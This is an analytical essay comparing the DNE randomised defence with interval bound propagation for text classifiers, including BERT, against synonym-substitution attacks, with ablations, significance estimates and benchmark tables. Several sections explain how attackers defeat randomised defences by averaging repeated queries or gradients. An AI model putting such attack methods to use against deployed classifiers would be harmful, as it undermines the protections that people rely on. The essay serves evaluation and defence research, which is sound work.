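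The gradient on the right gives the direction in which the correct label's probability rises fastest, so subtracting it lowers that probability. Softmax turns any $\eta$ into valid weights, which keeps the search inside the hull. (The published formula uses the length of the gradient instead of the gradient, presumably by mistake, because subtracting the same number from every entry would leave the weights unchanged.) DNE takes three steps with $\epsilon = 10$ and trains on the sentences from every step.

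Dong and colleagues run a similar search in their uncertified defence, but they add a penalty that pushes most of the weight onto a single word. They argue that without one, DNE's search may drift towards blends of words that match no real substitution. They did not test the penalty in DNE, but in their own method it raised a CNN's accuracy on IMDB from 61.6% to 75.7% under PWWS, a greedy attack that replaces the most influential words first, and from 75.1% to 78.2% under the genetic attack.

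### Moving the synonyms together

Training also adjusts the word vectors. A mixture depends on each of its vectors in proportion to that vector's weight, so each training step moves all the synonyms' vectors together. Ordinary adversarial training moves only the chosen substitute's vector, which can distort the synonyms' relative positions. Zhou and colleagues consider the joint movement crucial to DNE's robustness.

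An experiment by Dong and colleagues, whose defence moves vectors in the same way, suggests that the vectors alone can provide much of the protection. They froze the vectors from their robustly trained model and trained an LSTM on top in the normal way. The LSTM scored 73.4% on IMDB under the genetic attack, compared with 7.9% for an LSTM with standard vectors. Its clean accuracy was 84.1%, down from 88.5%.

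### A weighted vote over 16 samples

Zhou and colleagues define the ideal prediction as the label that the network $f$ gives most often over all random mixtures $\hat{x}$ of the input:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{y}\ \mathbb{P}_{\hat{x}}\big(f(\hat{x}) = y\big)$$

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly, so DNE draws 16 mixtures of the whole review and runs the network on each. It then averages the 16 sets of label probabilities, giving confident samples more weight. If sample $s$ assigns probability $p_s(c)$ to label $c$, and $y_s$ is its most probable label, then its weight is

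$$w_s = \sum_{c \neq y_s} \big(p_s(y_s) - p_s(c)\big)^3$$

The final prediction is the label with the largest weighted average.

The weighting comes from *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search* (Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019). The defence in that paper classifies an image by finding similar images in a huge database and averaging their predictions. With a database of a billion images, the weighting raised accuracy under a grey-box attack from 41.5% to 46.2%, but the defence failed against attackers who knew everything about it.

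Cubing the differences makes the weights very uneven. With two labels, a sample that is 95% confident has weight $0.9^3 = 0.729$, and one that is 60% confident has weight $0.2^3 = 0.008$. One sample at 95% for "negative" would outvote fifteen samples at 60% for "positive". The label that DNE returns can therefore differ from $g(x)$, so a theorem about the simple majority would not automatically apply to it.

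### Which parts matter most

Zhou and colleagues removed the parts of DNE one at a time and measured a CNN's accuracy on IMDB validation reviews. They ran the genetic attack without a language-model filter, which would have ruled out about 65% of the candidate substitutes, so it was the strongest attack they used. The first row gives accuracy in percent, and the others give the change in percentage points.

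| Version | Clean | PWWS | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete DNE | 86.2 | 81.4 | 75.4 |
| Without the wider hull | −0.1 | −14.2 | −45.0 |
| Without adversarial training | +1.6 | −7.8 | −34.6 |
| Without joint updating | 0.0 | −4.2 | −12.8 |
| Without the ensemble | −0.4 | −1.8 | −9.4 |

Most of the robustness comes from training. With a single sample instead of 16, the network still scores 66.0% under the genetic attack. Without the wider hull it scores 30.4%, and without both the wider hull and adversarial training it scores 17.0%. In this respect DNE is more like adversarial training than randomised smoothing, where the proof depends on the vote.

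Mixing also defends better than picking whole words. When Zhou and colleagues replaced each word with a random word from the wider set and kept the adversarial step, accuracy under the genetic attack was 54.6%, compared with 78.2% for evenly distributed mixtures. Clean accuracy was 85% with whole words and 82.4% with mixtures.

The ablation probably describes an older configuration. The published paper gives $\alpha$ values of 1.0 and 0.5 for its experiments, but the top row of the ablation is identical to the result Zhou and colleagues reported in 2020 for $\alpha = 0.1$ and a relative weight of 0.1 for outer words. The order of importance may well be the same under the published settings, but the sizes of the drops could differ.

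The results also depend heavily on the attack. The version without the wider hull looks reasonably robust under PWWS, at 67.2% accuracy, but falls to 30.4% under the genetic attack. Complete DNE loses only six points between the two attacks.

### Why random samples cannot rule out a failure

A proof would probably have to show that the network gives the correct label for every combination of points from the wider hulls of a review's words. Every sample would then be correct after any substitution, and so would the vote. DNE trains the network towards this condition but cannot check whether it holds.

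Random sampling cannot show that a network classifies every version of a review correctly, because there are too many versions. If a tester draws a million random versions of a typical IMDB review and the network classifies all of them correctly, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about three versions in a million fail. But a median review has about $10^{31}$ versions, so up to $3 \times 10^{25}$ of them could still fail, and an attacker, who does not search at random, needs to find only one.

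The limit is far weaker for DNE's own 16 samples. Even if all 16 are correct, the same calculation allows up to 17% of mixtures to fail. The limit also covers only mixtures of the words DNE received, not the mixtures it would draw after a substitution.

Researchers who study sampling distinguish the property it can establish from robustness to every perturbation. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) defines this property as robustness "to most rather than to all perturbations", and recommends it because protecting against every perturbation can reduce accuracy too much. According to *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025), a guarantee based on samples must state both the share of failures it tolerates and the risk that the true share is higher.

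Better sampling does not remove the limitation. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and Teh, 2018) adapts a technique for estimating the probability of very rare events. If the method finds a failure, it proves that the network can fail, but if it finds none, the result is only a statistical estimate.

Training for robustness to most changes can even mean putting less emphasis on the worst ones. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) increase the probability of a correct answer under random changes by giving extreme adversarial examples less weight in training. This makes sense if changes occur by chance, but an attacker would look for exactly those examples.

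Random samples also do little to make a network robust. In Huang and colleagues' exhaustive test of typing errors, adding random errors to the training data raised true robust accuracy from 10.3% to only 13.7%. Dong and colleagues' defence, which searches for damaging mixtures, outscored random substitution by 46 points on IMDB but only 7.8 on the much shorter SNLI texts.

### Why a gradient search cannot either

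A gradient search targets failures, so it usually finds more of them than random sampling does. But it only follows the slope from where it starts, so if the network's error has several peaks within the hull, the search may climb a low one and miss a higher one nearby. Zhou and colleagues describe the points it finds as "local" worst cases. More steps and more starting points would improve the odds of finding a higher peak, but they would not prove that none remains.

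A gradient-based search can miss a failure even in a short text. Huang and colleagues' exhaustive check found that changing "fails loudly in execution" to "fails aloud in execution" flipped a review's predicted label from negative to positive. HotFlip, which also uses gradients, had missed this change. The failures that remain in a DNE-trained network are likely to be hard to find with gradient-based search, because training has already corrected many of the others.

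DNE's search for weak points also takes place only during training, on the training reviews. The network changes after each round, so a point that was safe earlier may not stay safe. DNE never searches the hulls of a new review, whereas IBP calculates a certificate on the finished network for that particular review.

### Why the vote itself provides no limit

Random votes can support a proof of robustness if there is a limit on how much a substitution can change them. Suppose 90% of all possible samples favour the correct label. If no allowed attack could reduce this share by more than 30 points, the correct label would keep its majority. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, prove such a limit for a defence that samples whole words. Their proof uses the overlap between the lists from which the defence draws replacements for a word and for its synonyms.

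The same argument gives no bound for DNE, because the samples drawn for a word and for its substitute barely overlap. The hulls of the two words share a visible area in Zhou and colleagues' two-dimensional illustration, but with 300 dimensions and a handful of synonyms they generally share no volume. Almost every mixture drawn for "funny" contains a little of some word that is not on the list for "comical", and no mixture of the "comical" list would normally reproduce it exactly. An argument from overlap therefore cannot rule out a complete change in the vote.

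In practice, nearby mixtures usually get similar predictions, and DNE's training encourages this. Proving that they must would require a limit on how quickly the network's output can change between nearby points, which DNE neither imposes nor calculates.

### "With high probability"

Zhou and colleagues nevertheless write that by minimising the error at the worst points, they can "guarantee with high probability that the model is robust at any point" in the hull. They do not say how high the probability is, or whether it is over the random mixtures, the reviews or the training runs, as it could be. Each would need a different proof, and the paper contains none of them. Its only derivation involving a lower bound concerns the training objective, an average over random mixtures, and holds only approximately.

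Their own results also contradict a literal reading of the sentence. In the ablation, complete DNE classified 86.2% of reviews correctly before the genetic attack and 75.4% afterwards. The attack therefore succeeded on about one in eight of the reviews that DNE had classified correctly, using ordinary synonyms, which are all points in the hull. The sentence is defensible only as an informal claim that the trained network usually withstands substitutions, which the attack scores support. The 2020 version describes the same algorithm without promising a guarantee.

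## The head-to-head results on text classification

Zhou and colleagues compared DNE with IBP on three datasets. DNE scored higher in every comparison, both on unaltered texts and under attack, where its lead ranged from 0.3 to 19.6 points. But accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and DNE provides no lower bound.

### Datasets, networks and attacks

The datasets were IMDB, whose reviews average 255 words; AG News, whose articles average 43 words and fall into four categories; and the sentence-pair task SNLI. For IMDB and AG News, Zhou and colleagues used a bag-of-words model, a CNN and an LSTM. For SNLI, they used a bag-of-words model, an attention model that compares the words of the two sentences, and a version of BERT with 110 million parameters.

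They attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test examples from each dataset with PWWS and the genetic attack. Jia and colleagues ran the genetic attack for 40 rounds with a population of 60 altered texts.

Zhou and colleagues ran the genetic attack with a language-model filter and also without one, which makes the attack stronger. In Jia and colleagues' version, the filter checks the six words on either side of a substitution. It rejects the substitute if the log-probability of the passage drops by more than 5, making the passage more than about 150 times less likely.

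The comparison also includes adversarial training, which expands the training data with altered texts found by an attack. Each table cell gives the percent accuracy on unaltered texts, then under PWWS, the filtered genetic attack and the unfiltered genetic attack.

| Dataset and network | DNE | IBP | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words | 84.5 / 81.1 / 81.3 / 79.0 | 79.6 / 75.4 / 70.5 / 66.9 | 86.4 / 77.4 / 80.0 / 77.2 |
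| IMDB, CNN | 84.4 / 79.6 / 79.9 / 77.8 | 79.6 / 76.3 / 75.0 / 70.9 | 87.0 / 72.1 / 76.0 / 72.0 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 87.5 / 84.0 / 84.3 / 82.8 | 76.8 / 72.2 / 64.7 / 64.3 | 85.6 / 35.4 / 56.6 / 32.0 |
| AG News, bag of words | 89.5 / 89.1 / 89.1 / 88.7 | 87.4 / 85.1 / 86.8 / 81.3 | 88.8 / 84.5 / 85.7 / 82.5 |
| AG News, CNN | 91.3 / 90.3 / 89.6 / 89.1 | 87.8 / 86.2 / 86.7 / 82.7 | 88.4 / 80.2 / 82.5 / 75.3 |
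| AG News, LSTM | 92.0 / 91.2 / 91.0 / 89.4 | 84.0 / 82.3 / 82.9 / 77.9 | 92.4 / 85.4 / 87.1 / 78.8 |
| SNLI, bag of words | 79.8 / 76.3 / 75.3 / 71.5 | 79.3 / 74.9 / 75.0 / 71.0 | 80.4 / 67.9 / 71.0 / 59.5 |
| SNLI, attention | 80.2 / 77.4 / 76.7 / 74.6 | 77.3 / 72.8 / 73.7 / 70.5 | 81.9 / 71.7 / 73.8 / 65.2 |
| SNLI, BERT | 90.1 / 71.5 / 80.1 / 62.7 | none | 89.4 / 68.2 / 79.0 / 58.2 |

Undefended IMDB networks kept at most 0.2% accuracy under the unfiltered genetic attack, so all three methods help a great deal. With the IMDB CNN, DNE leads IBP by 4.8 points on unaltered reviews and by 3.3 to 6.9 points under attack. The lead is much larger with the LSTM, where IBP's bounds are loosest. With the SNLI bag-of-words model, DNE and IBP are only 0.3 to 1.4 points apart under attack.

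The results of adversarial training depend heavily on the network. With the IMDB bag-of-words model, it beats IBP in all four columns, but with the LSTM, its accuracy under the unfiltered genetic attack is only 32.0%, half of IBP's.

### Which leads exceed sampling error

A different 1,000 texts would have given slightly different scores. If a score is the share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen texts, its standard error is

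$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 75% on 1,000 texts has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The standard error of a gap combines those of both scores, so for DNE's 79.9% and IBP's 75.0% under the filtered genetic attack, it is $\sqrt{1.27^2 + 1.37^2} \approx 1.9$ points. A gap between scores in this range therefore needs to exceed about 3.7 points to be significant at the usual 95% level. On AG News, where the scores are higher, about 3 points are enough.

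IBP has results for eight of the nine networks, which gives 24 comparisons under attack, and DNE's lead passes the test in 18. The exceptions are all three attacks on the SNLI bag-of-words model, the filtered genetic attack on the SNLI attention model and on the AG News bag-of-words model, and PWWS on the IMDB CNN. DNE's 4.9-point lead on the IMDB CNN under the filtered genetic attack passes, but its 95% interval runs from about 1 to 9 points.

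This calculation treats the two samples as independent. If both defences were tested on the same texts, the error would probably be smaller, because some texts are hard for any network. The calculation also leaves out the variation between training runs, which would make the error larger, but Zhou and colleagues give no figures for it.

DNE also has higher clean accuracy than IBP. Its leads of 4.8 to 10.7 points on IMDB are too large for sampling error to explain. Its half-point lead with the SNLI bag-of-words model could be sampling error, even if it came from the full test set of 9,824 sentence pairs. Measuring clean accuracy requires no attack, so DNE's clean-accuracy advantage over this version of IBP is well established on IMDB.

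### Setting IBP's certificates beside DNE's scores

Zhou and colleagues tested IBP only with attacks and did not report its certified accuracy. Jia and colleagues' certified figures can fill this gap if the two experiments allowed the same substitutions.

Zhou and colleagues appear to have used the same setting and synonym sets as Jia and colleagues. They say that they did, and their 2020 version describes the same eight nearest neighbours in a vector space that keeps antonyms apart. All five of the IBP results they report under the filtered genetic attack on IMDB and SNLI also match, to the decimal, those that Jia and colleagues published in 2019.

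Five identical results are unlikely to be a coincidence, especially since Jia and colleagues used all 9,824 SNLI test pairs and Zhou and colleagues say they used 1,000. Zhou and colleagues most likely copied the older scores. This makes it safer to apply the certificates to IBP's row, but it weakens the comparison with DNE, whose networks differ slightly. For example, Jia and colleagues' bag-of-words model for IMDB has two layers after the averaging step, and Zhou and colleagues' has one. The language models behind the two filters may also differ.

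The table below gives the figures for the filtered attack in percent, subject to those reservations. The last column is DNE's lead over IBP in accuracy under attack, in percentage points.

| Dataset and network | IBP, certified | IBP, under attack | DNE, under attack | DNE's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words | 68.9 | 70.5 | 81.3 | 10.8 |
| IMDB, CNN | 74.2 | 75.0 | 79.9 | 4.9 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 63.0 | 64.7 | 84.3 | 19.6 |
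| SNLI, bag of words | 72.7 | 75.0 | 75.3 | 0.3 |
| SNLI, attention | 72.4 | 73.7 | 76.7 | 3.0 |

Write $R$ for robust accuracy in percent. For the IMDB CNN, the tested reviews establish only that

$$74.2 \le R_{\text{IBP}} \le 75.0, \qquad 0 \le R_{\text{DNE}} \le 79.9$$

DNE could therefore be up to 5.7 points more robust than IBP, or far less robust. A lower limit of zero on DNE's robust accuracy is surely too pessimistic, but the experiment provides no better one. IBP's score could fall by at most 0.8 points, because of its certificates. A stronger attack that lowered DNE's score by another 4.9 points could eliminate its lead, and a drop of more than 5.7 points would put IBP ahead whatever IBP's exact robust accuracy.

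DNE classified 799 of every 1,000 reviews correctly under the filtered attack, a lead of 4.9 points. A better attack would have to break 49 of those 799, or one in 16, to erase that lead. For the LSTM, it would have to break 196 of 843, nearly one in four, so DNE's advantage there is much more likely to be real. On SNLI with the bag-of-words model, three more successful attacks per thousand examples would erase DNE's lead.

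Jia and colleagues used the filter when they certified the test reviews, so the certificates apply only to the filtered attack. IBP's bag-of-words model can score 66.9% under the unfiltered attack on IMDB, below its certified accuracy of 68.9%, because that attack used words the certificates do not cover.

For the unfiltered case, the instructions that Jia and colleagues published with their code give a certified accuracy of about 66% for the CNN on development reviews. IBP's unfiltered robust accuracy is therefore probably between about 66% and 70.9%, while DNE's is at most 77.8%. An attack would have to lower DNE's accuracy by about seven more points to erase its lead, so the unfiltered results favour DNE somewhat more.

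### How much a stronger attack can change the ranking

Zhou and colleagues also tested a simpler randomised defence, and the results show how much a ranking can depend on the attack. The defence replaces every word with a randomly chosen synonym, both in training and at prediction, and combines the predictions from 16 random copies. The table gives the results for the IMDB CNN, in percent.

| Defence | Clean | PWWS | Genetic, filtered | Genetic, unfiltered |
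|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random synonyms | 87.7 | 75.0 | 58.9 | 39.9 |
| IBP | 79.6 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 70.9 |
| DNE | 84.4 | 79.6 | 79.9 | 77.8 |

Random synonyms look as robust as IBP under PWWS, where the 1.3-point difference is within sampling error, and they are eight points more accurate on unaltered reviews. But they fall 31 points behind IBP under the unfiltered genetic attack, so testing only with PWWS would have led to the wrong conclusion.

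DNE's accuracy is only 1.8 points lower under the unfiltered genetic attack than under PWWS. This is evidence in its favour, because a defence that only exploited a weakness of PWWS would probably have lost much more. But the genetic attack was the strongest that Zhou and colleagues tried, and it is older than DNE. Neither attack is adaptive, meaning designed with knowledge of the defence.

Huang and colleagues exhaustively checked short texts and found that the attack overstated an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy by two points with synonyms and by 49 points with typing errors. DNE would keep its lead with the IMDB CNN if the error were two points, but an error of five points is quite possible on IMDB reviews, which are much longer.

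DNE also did well when the attacker used synonyms that the defence had not seen in training. Zhou and colleagues tested this with CNNs and LSTMs under TextFooler, which chooses its own substitutes. DNE's average accuracy was 13.4 points higher than that of adversarial training on IMDB and 30.6 points higher on AG News. They do not report IBP's results, so the test doesn't show whether DNE kept its lead over IBP.

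### What changed between the two versions of the paper

Zhou and colleagues published a first version of the experiment in June 2020. The rows for IBP and adversarial training are the same in both versions, but DNE's results changed for seven of the nine networks. Some of the changes are as large as DNE's lead over IBP. These are the scores for the AG News CNN, in percent.

| Defence and version | Clean | PWWS | Genetic, filtered | Genetic, unfiltered |
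|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNE, 2020 | 87.3 | 85.7 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| DNE, 2021 | 91.3 | 90.3 | 89.6 | 89.1 |
| IBP, both versions | 87.8 | 86.2 | 86.7 | 82.7 |

In 2020, IBP led DNE on unaltered articles and under two of the three attacks, by less than a point each time. Zhou and colleagues mentioned the filtered genetic attack as the only exception to DNE's lead under attack, but IBP also led under PWWS. By 2021, DNE had gained about four points in every column and led in all of them.

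Both versions list the same DNE settings for AG News, so those settings do not explain the gain. The undefended CNN's clean accuracy also rose, from 89.0% to 91.5%. Zhou and colleagues may have improved the network or its training without retraining the IBP version. In that case, part of DNE's lead on AG News would come from a better network rather than the defence.

On IMDB, DNE's settings were changed to give more weight to synonyms and to synonyms of synonyms. The CNN's accuracy on unaltered reviews dropped from 87.9% to 84.4%, which cut DNE's lead over IBP from 8.3 points to 4.8. Under the unfiltered genetic attack, the CNN's accuracy rose from 76.5% to 77.8%, and the LSTM's rose more, from 77.2% to 82.8%.

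Parts of the 2021 text no longer match the 2021 table. For the IMDB LSTM under the unfiltered genetic attack, the text gives 82.2% for DNE and 8.1% for random synonyms, but the table gives 82.8% and 35.5%. The 8.1% is the 2020 figure. The text also repeats the claim that DNE outperforms adversarial training on unaltered IMDB reviews. This was true of all three networks in 2020, but in the 2021 table adversarial training is ahead with the bag-of-words model and the CNN. None of these errors changes the comparison with IBP by more than a fraction of a point.

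### DNE with BERT

DNE's other advantage is that it works with BERT. Zhou and colleagues left IBP's BERT results blank because nobody had shown that IBP could be applied to BERT. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports a later attempt to do so, which produced no usable certificates because the intervals became too loose in such a deep network.

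With BERT, DNE reaches 90.1% clean accuracy on SNLI, compared with 79.3% for the best IBP-trained network, but it is not consistently more robust. Under the filtered genetic attack, DNE with BERT scores 80.1%, five points above the IBP-trained bag-of-words model. The IBP-trained model leads by 71.0% to 62.7% under the unfiltered attack and by 74.9% to 71.5% under PWWS.

This may be because BERT relies more on context, so substitutes that do not fit a sentence disrupt its predictions more. DNE can protect BERT for someone who wants its clean accuracy, which IBP cannot do, but the much simpler IBP-trained model may be more robust against unfiltered attacks. On SNLI, DNE's advantage over adversarial training with BERT is also modest, at 1.1 points under the filtered genetic attack and 4.5 under the unfiltered one.

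### Better interval training

The comparison uses a 2019 version of IBP, and the method has improved since. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, retrained IBP on IMDB with the same synonym sets. They used a larger CNN, which reads runs of two, three and four words, and tuned its training. Its certified accuracy was 76.7%, compared with the 67.8% they list for Jia and colleagues' CNN. The lower figure is close to the 66% in the instructions for the 2019 code, so both probably cover the unfiltered synonym sets.

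If so, better tuning and a larger network had already removed most of DNE's lead over IBP with a CNN. DNE's 77.8% under the unfiltered genetic attack is an upper bound, only about one point above a certified 76.7%.

Wang and colleagues then also trained the word vectors. Zhou and colleagues had suggested that keeping the vectors fixed might be hurting certified defences. The new method shrinks the box around each word's synonyms directly. For a word $x$ with synonym set $S(x)$, it measures the size of the box by

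$$d(x) = \sum_{j} \max_{w \in S(x)} \big|\phi(x)_j - \phi(w)_j\big|$$

where $\phi(x)_j$ is the $j$-th number in the word's vector. In each coordinate, only the most distant synonym counts, because that synonym determines how far the box extends. Training reduces $d(x)$ and at the same time pushes the word away from randomly chosen words that are not its synonyms, until they are a set distance apart. Without this second part, chains of synonyms would pull unrelated words together as well.

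With the new vectors, certified accuracy on IMDB rose to 84.8% after IBP training and was 72.4% after one pass of ordinary training instead. The IBP-trained network with these vectors scored 86.1% on 1,000 reviews under the genetic attack, so its clean accuracy on those reviews was at least that high.

Wang and colleagues' tuned IBP network without the new vectors scored 74.9% under the genetic attack, below its certified 76.7%. The attack score comes from a sample of 1,000 reviews, so if the certified figure comes from the full test set, sampling error could easily account for this apparent contradiction.

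The certified accuracy of 84.8% is seven points higher than DNE's score with a CNN under the unfiltered genetic attack, and slightly higher than that CNN's clean accuracy. A stronger attack could only lower DNE's score, so if the synonym sets match, the newer IBP-trained CNN is more robust than the DNE-trained one. DNE's best IMDB network, the LSTM, scores 82.8% under the same attack. Its clean accuracy of 87.5% may be higher than the newer network's. The networks also differ in size, and a larger CNN might have improved DNE's scores.

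## Why attack tests overrate randomised defences

The attacks in Zhou and colleagues' comparison change a word, check the classifier's scores and keep the change if the correct label's score has dropped. A randomised defence returns different scores each time it classifies the same text, so an attack may discard a damaging substitution or keep a useless one. The attack can then miss a version of the review that would fool the classifier, and the tester counts this failure as robustness. An IBP-trained network always gives the same text the same scores, so its results do not contain this error.

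### How noise misleads a search

Many word-substitution attacks start by estimating how much each word matters. TextFooler's estimate is the loss in score when it deletes the word:

$$I_i = f_y(x) - f_y(x_{-i})$$

Here $f_y$ is the classifier's score for the correct label $y$, and $x_{-i}$ is the text without word $i$. In *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) designed the AdvFooler defence to disturb this estimate. It adds a little random noise before every layer of a trained network, without retraining. They prove that when the noise is small, a word's measured importance varies randomly around its true value. In one news article, the noise changed the word ranked as most important from "Airlines" to "Yesterday".

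Suppose that deleting one word lowers the score by 0.05 and deleting another lowers it by 0.03, and that the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.05. The attack compares two noisy scores, so the noise in their difference has a standard deviation of $0.05 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.07$, more than three times the true difference of 0.02. The attack ranks the two words in the wrong order about 39% of the time.

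On IMDB, AdvFooler's noise raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 11.9% to 49.1% without any change to the network's weights. Clean accuracy stayed at about 92%. Since the noise rarely changes the label of an ordinary review, many of the altered reviews that fool the plain network probably fool the noisy one too. The exceptions are reviews that only just cross the boundary between two labels, where noise can restore the original label.

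### Averaging restores the signal

An attacker can remove most of the noise by submitting each text several times and averaging the scores. Averaging over $n$ queries per text divides the standard deviation of the noise by $\sqrt{n}$. In the example above, 100 queries per text reduce the noise in the comparison to 0.007, so the attack misranks the two words about 0.2% of the time.

Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could roughly recover the original importance scores by averaging over repeated queries, but they did not test such an attacker. The 49.1% therefore applies only to attackers who do not average.

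White-box attackers can average gradients instead of scores. If $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are independent random draws and $L$ is the loss that the attacker wants to increase, the attacker follows

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{s=1}^{k} \nabla_{\tilde{x}}\, L\big(f(\tilde{x};\, r_s),\, y\big)$$

A single gradient gives the most harmful direction for one random draw, but that direction may be useless for the next. Averaging gradients over many draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT), gives a direction that raises the average loss across them. With enough draws, the attacker is in effect attacking a fixed function.

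Noise can also make a defence look worse than it is. An attack that stops at the first wrong label may have found a text that the classifier usually labels correctly. Hoang and colleagues corrected for this when they tested AdvFooler against an attack that sees only labels. They submitted each apparent success five times and used the most frequent label. BERT's accuracy under this attack was 58.3% without AdvFooler and between 78.8% and 85.7% with it, depending on the amount of noise. The correction is fair to the defence, but an attacker could run the same check during the search and keep searching if the most frequent label was still correct.

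### The record in image classification

Image researchers learned about this problem early. The 2017 paper *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* proposed randomly resizing and padding each image before classifying it. The iterative attack DeepFool reduced the accuracy of three standard networks to 0%, but with the random layers added, they scored between 97.7% and 98.3%. In a harder test, the attacker knew about the random layers but calculated gradients for only one fixed pattern of resizing and padding. Iterative attacks still had almost no effect on the defended networks.

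Neither attacker averaged over many patterns. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues report in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that the defence's designers and a colleague later overcame it by applying the same random transformations within the attack.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes a wider group of defences that make gradient-based attacks fail without removing the harmful inputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three types: randomised defences, defences that make gradients incorrect or non-existent, and defences that chain so many calculations together that the gradients vanish or explode. The 2018 study examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and circumvented seven of them with attacks adapted to these types.

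Some randomised defences have done well even when their designers attacked them by averaging over the noise. Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, add noise to each pixel and then replace it with the nearest of a few representative colours. The replacement step has no useful gradient, so they attacked a smooth approximation of it and averaged the gradients over independent copies. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a network kept 94.4% accuracy under attack with this defence, versus 12.0% without it. The defence also has a proved lower bound, so this attack is not the only evidence for it.

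In *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019), Pinot, Meunier and colleagues also used EOT to test networks with injected noise. They found the networks competitive with the best defences of the time, though more noise lowered clean accuracy.

Designers can still overlook a weakness when they attack their own defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences published at leading conferences, even though the designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, so the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Tailored attacks have since often succeeded against defences for large language models where standard attacks had failed.

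### How much of DNE's score could be noise

DNE averages the model's scores over 16 random copies of a text, so the result contains about a quarter as much noise as the scores from a single copy. Zhou and colleagues report no attack that repeats its queries and averages the results to reduce the noise further.

An ablation of DNE suggests that noise is not its main protection. A version that uses one copy gives the attacker noisier scores than the full version. If noise were the main protection, this version should have scored higher, but its accuracy under the unfiltered genetic attack was 9.4 points lower. The evidence is not conclusive, because a single copy also makes more random errors, which help the attack.

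Averaging would therefore probably hurt DNE less than AdvFooler, which doesn't change how the network is trained. But even a small drop in DNE's accuracy could matter, because its lead over IBP with the IMDB CNN is narrow.

### DNE in a common benchmark

*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared eleven text defences under common rules. The researchers trained every defence on BERT and attacked 1,000 texts from each of two datasets. Three of them had helped to develop DNE, so they had no obvious reason to treat it unfairly.

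The researchers used three attacks: TextFooler; TextBugger, which can also alter characters; and BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to suggest substitutes. The attackers took synonyms from word vectors that keep antonyms apart, while defences that needed a synonym list had to build it from ordinary word vectors. For defences that combine several random copies, the researchers averaged the network's raw scores over 16 copies on IMDB and 100 on AG News. This replaced DNE's confidence-weighted average.

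Each cell of the table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack, in percent.

| Defence | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 / 19.1 / 23.5 / 27.2 | 92.1 / 10.3 / 5.3 / 5.8 |
| Adversarial data augmentation | 94.4 / 38.6 / 43.3 / 42.9 | 91.9 / 19.0 / 16.1 / 7.4 |
| DNE | 93.9 / 28.7 / 28.2 / 42.4 | 90.4 / 28.0 / 26.5 / 27.0 |
| Dong and colleagues' defence | 92.3 / 28.2 / 37.0 / 32.7 | 87.8 / 19.4 / 14.1 / 11.0 |
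| SAFER | 94.3 / 31.8 / 41.2 / 39.3 | 91.5 / 39.5 / 40.0 / 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 / 37.9 / 45.0 / 49.5 | 92.3 / 22.0 / 18.0 / 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 / 51.5 / 55.9 / 41.8 | 93.2 / 45.3 / 42.9 / 39.9 |

RanMASK hides random words before classifying a text. FreeLB++, the researchers' own form of adversarial training, shifts word vectors in whichever direction raises the loss, so it needs no synonym list. It uses no randomness at prediction.

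DNE kept only 26.5% to 28.0% accuracy on IMDB, compared with about 80% in its original tests on smaller networks. An undefended BERT kept 5% to 10%. FreeLB++ beat DNE in five of the six attack tests and had higher clean accuracy on both datasets. DNE led the sixth test by 0.6 points, which is well within sampling error.

The benchmark does not show which change lowered DNE's scores, because the networks, attacks, synonyms and averaging rule all differed from those in the original tests. It also has no entry for IBP, so it does not show whether DNE or IBP is more robust.

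Limits on the attacks probably raise the scores. An attack could change at most 10% of the words in an IMDB review and 30% in a news article, with at most 50 candidate substitutes per word. It also had to keep the altered text similar to the original, as measured by a separate language model.

Attacks could make at most 50 queries per word of text, or 10,400 for an average IMDB review of 208 words. TextFooler used about 1,220 per review against DNE, so an attacker who repeated every query nine times would exceed the limit. This left little room for averaging over repeated queries. Li and colleagues also left out genetic attacks because they need many queries and did poorly under the limit in preliminary tests.

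Scores also depend on details of the set-up. When Hoang and colleagues followed the same guidelines two years later, undefended BERT scored 36.8% on AG News under TextFooler and SAFER scored 46.7%, compared with 19.1% and 31.8% in the original benchmark. Comparisons within one study are therefore safer than comparisons between studies, even when the studies follow the same guidelines.

### Votes that hide the damage

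Li and colleagues also measured how much a defence can gain by changing only the form of its output. They tested SAFER and two versions of RanMASK on AG News, once with averaged scores and once with votes. With voting, each random copy casts one vote for a label, and the attacker sees each label's share. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Defence | Clean | TextFooler, averaged scores | TextFooler, votes |
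|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 78.6 |
| RanMASK, 5% of words hidden | 94.5 | 21.5 | 68.6 |
| RanMASK, 90% of words hidden | 91.7 | 37.9 | 47.9 |

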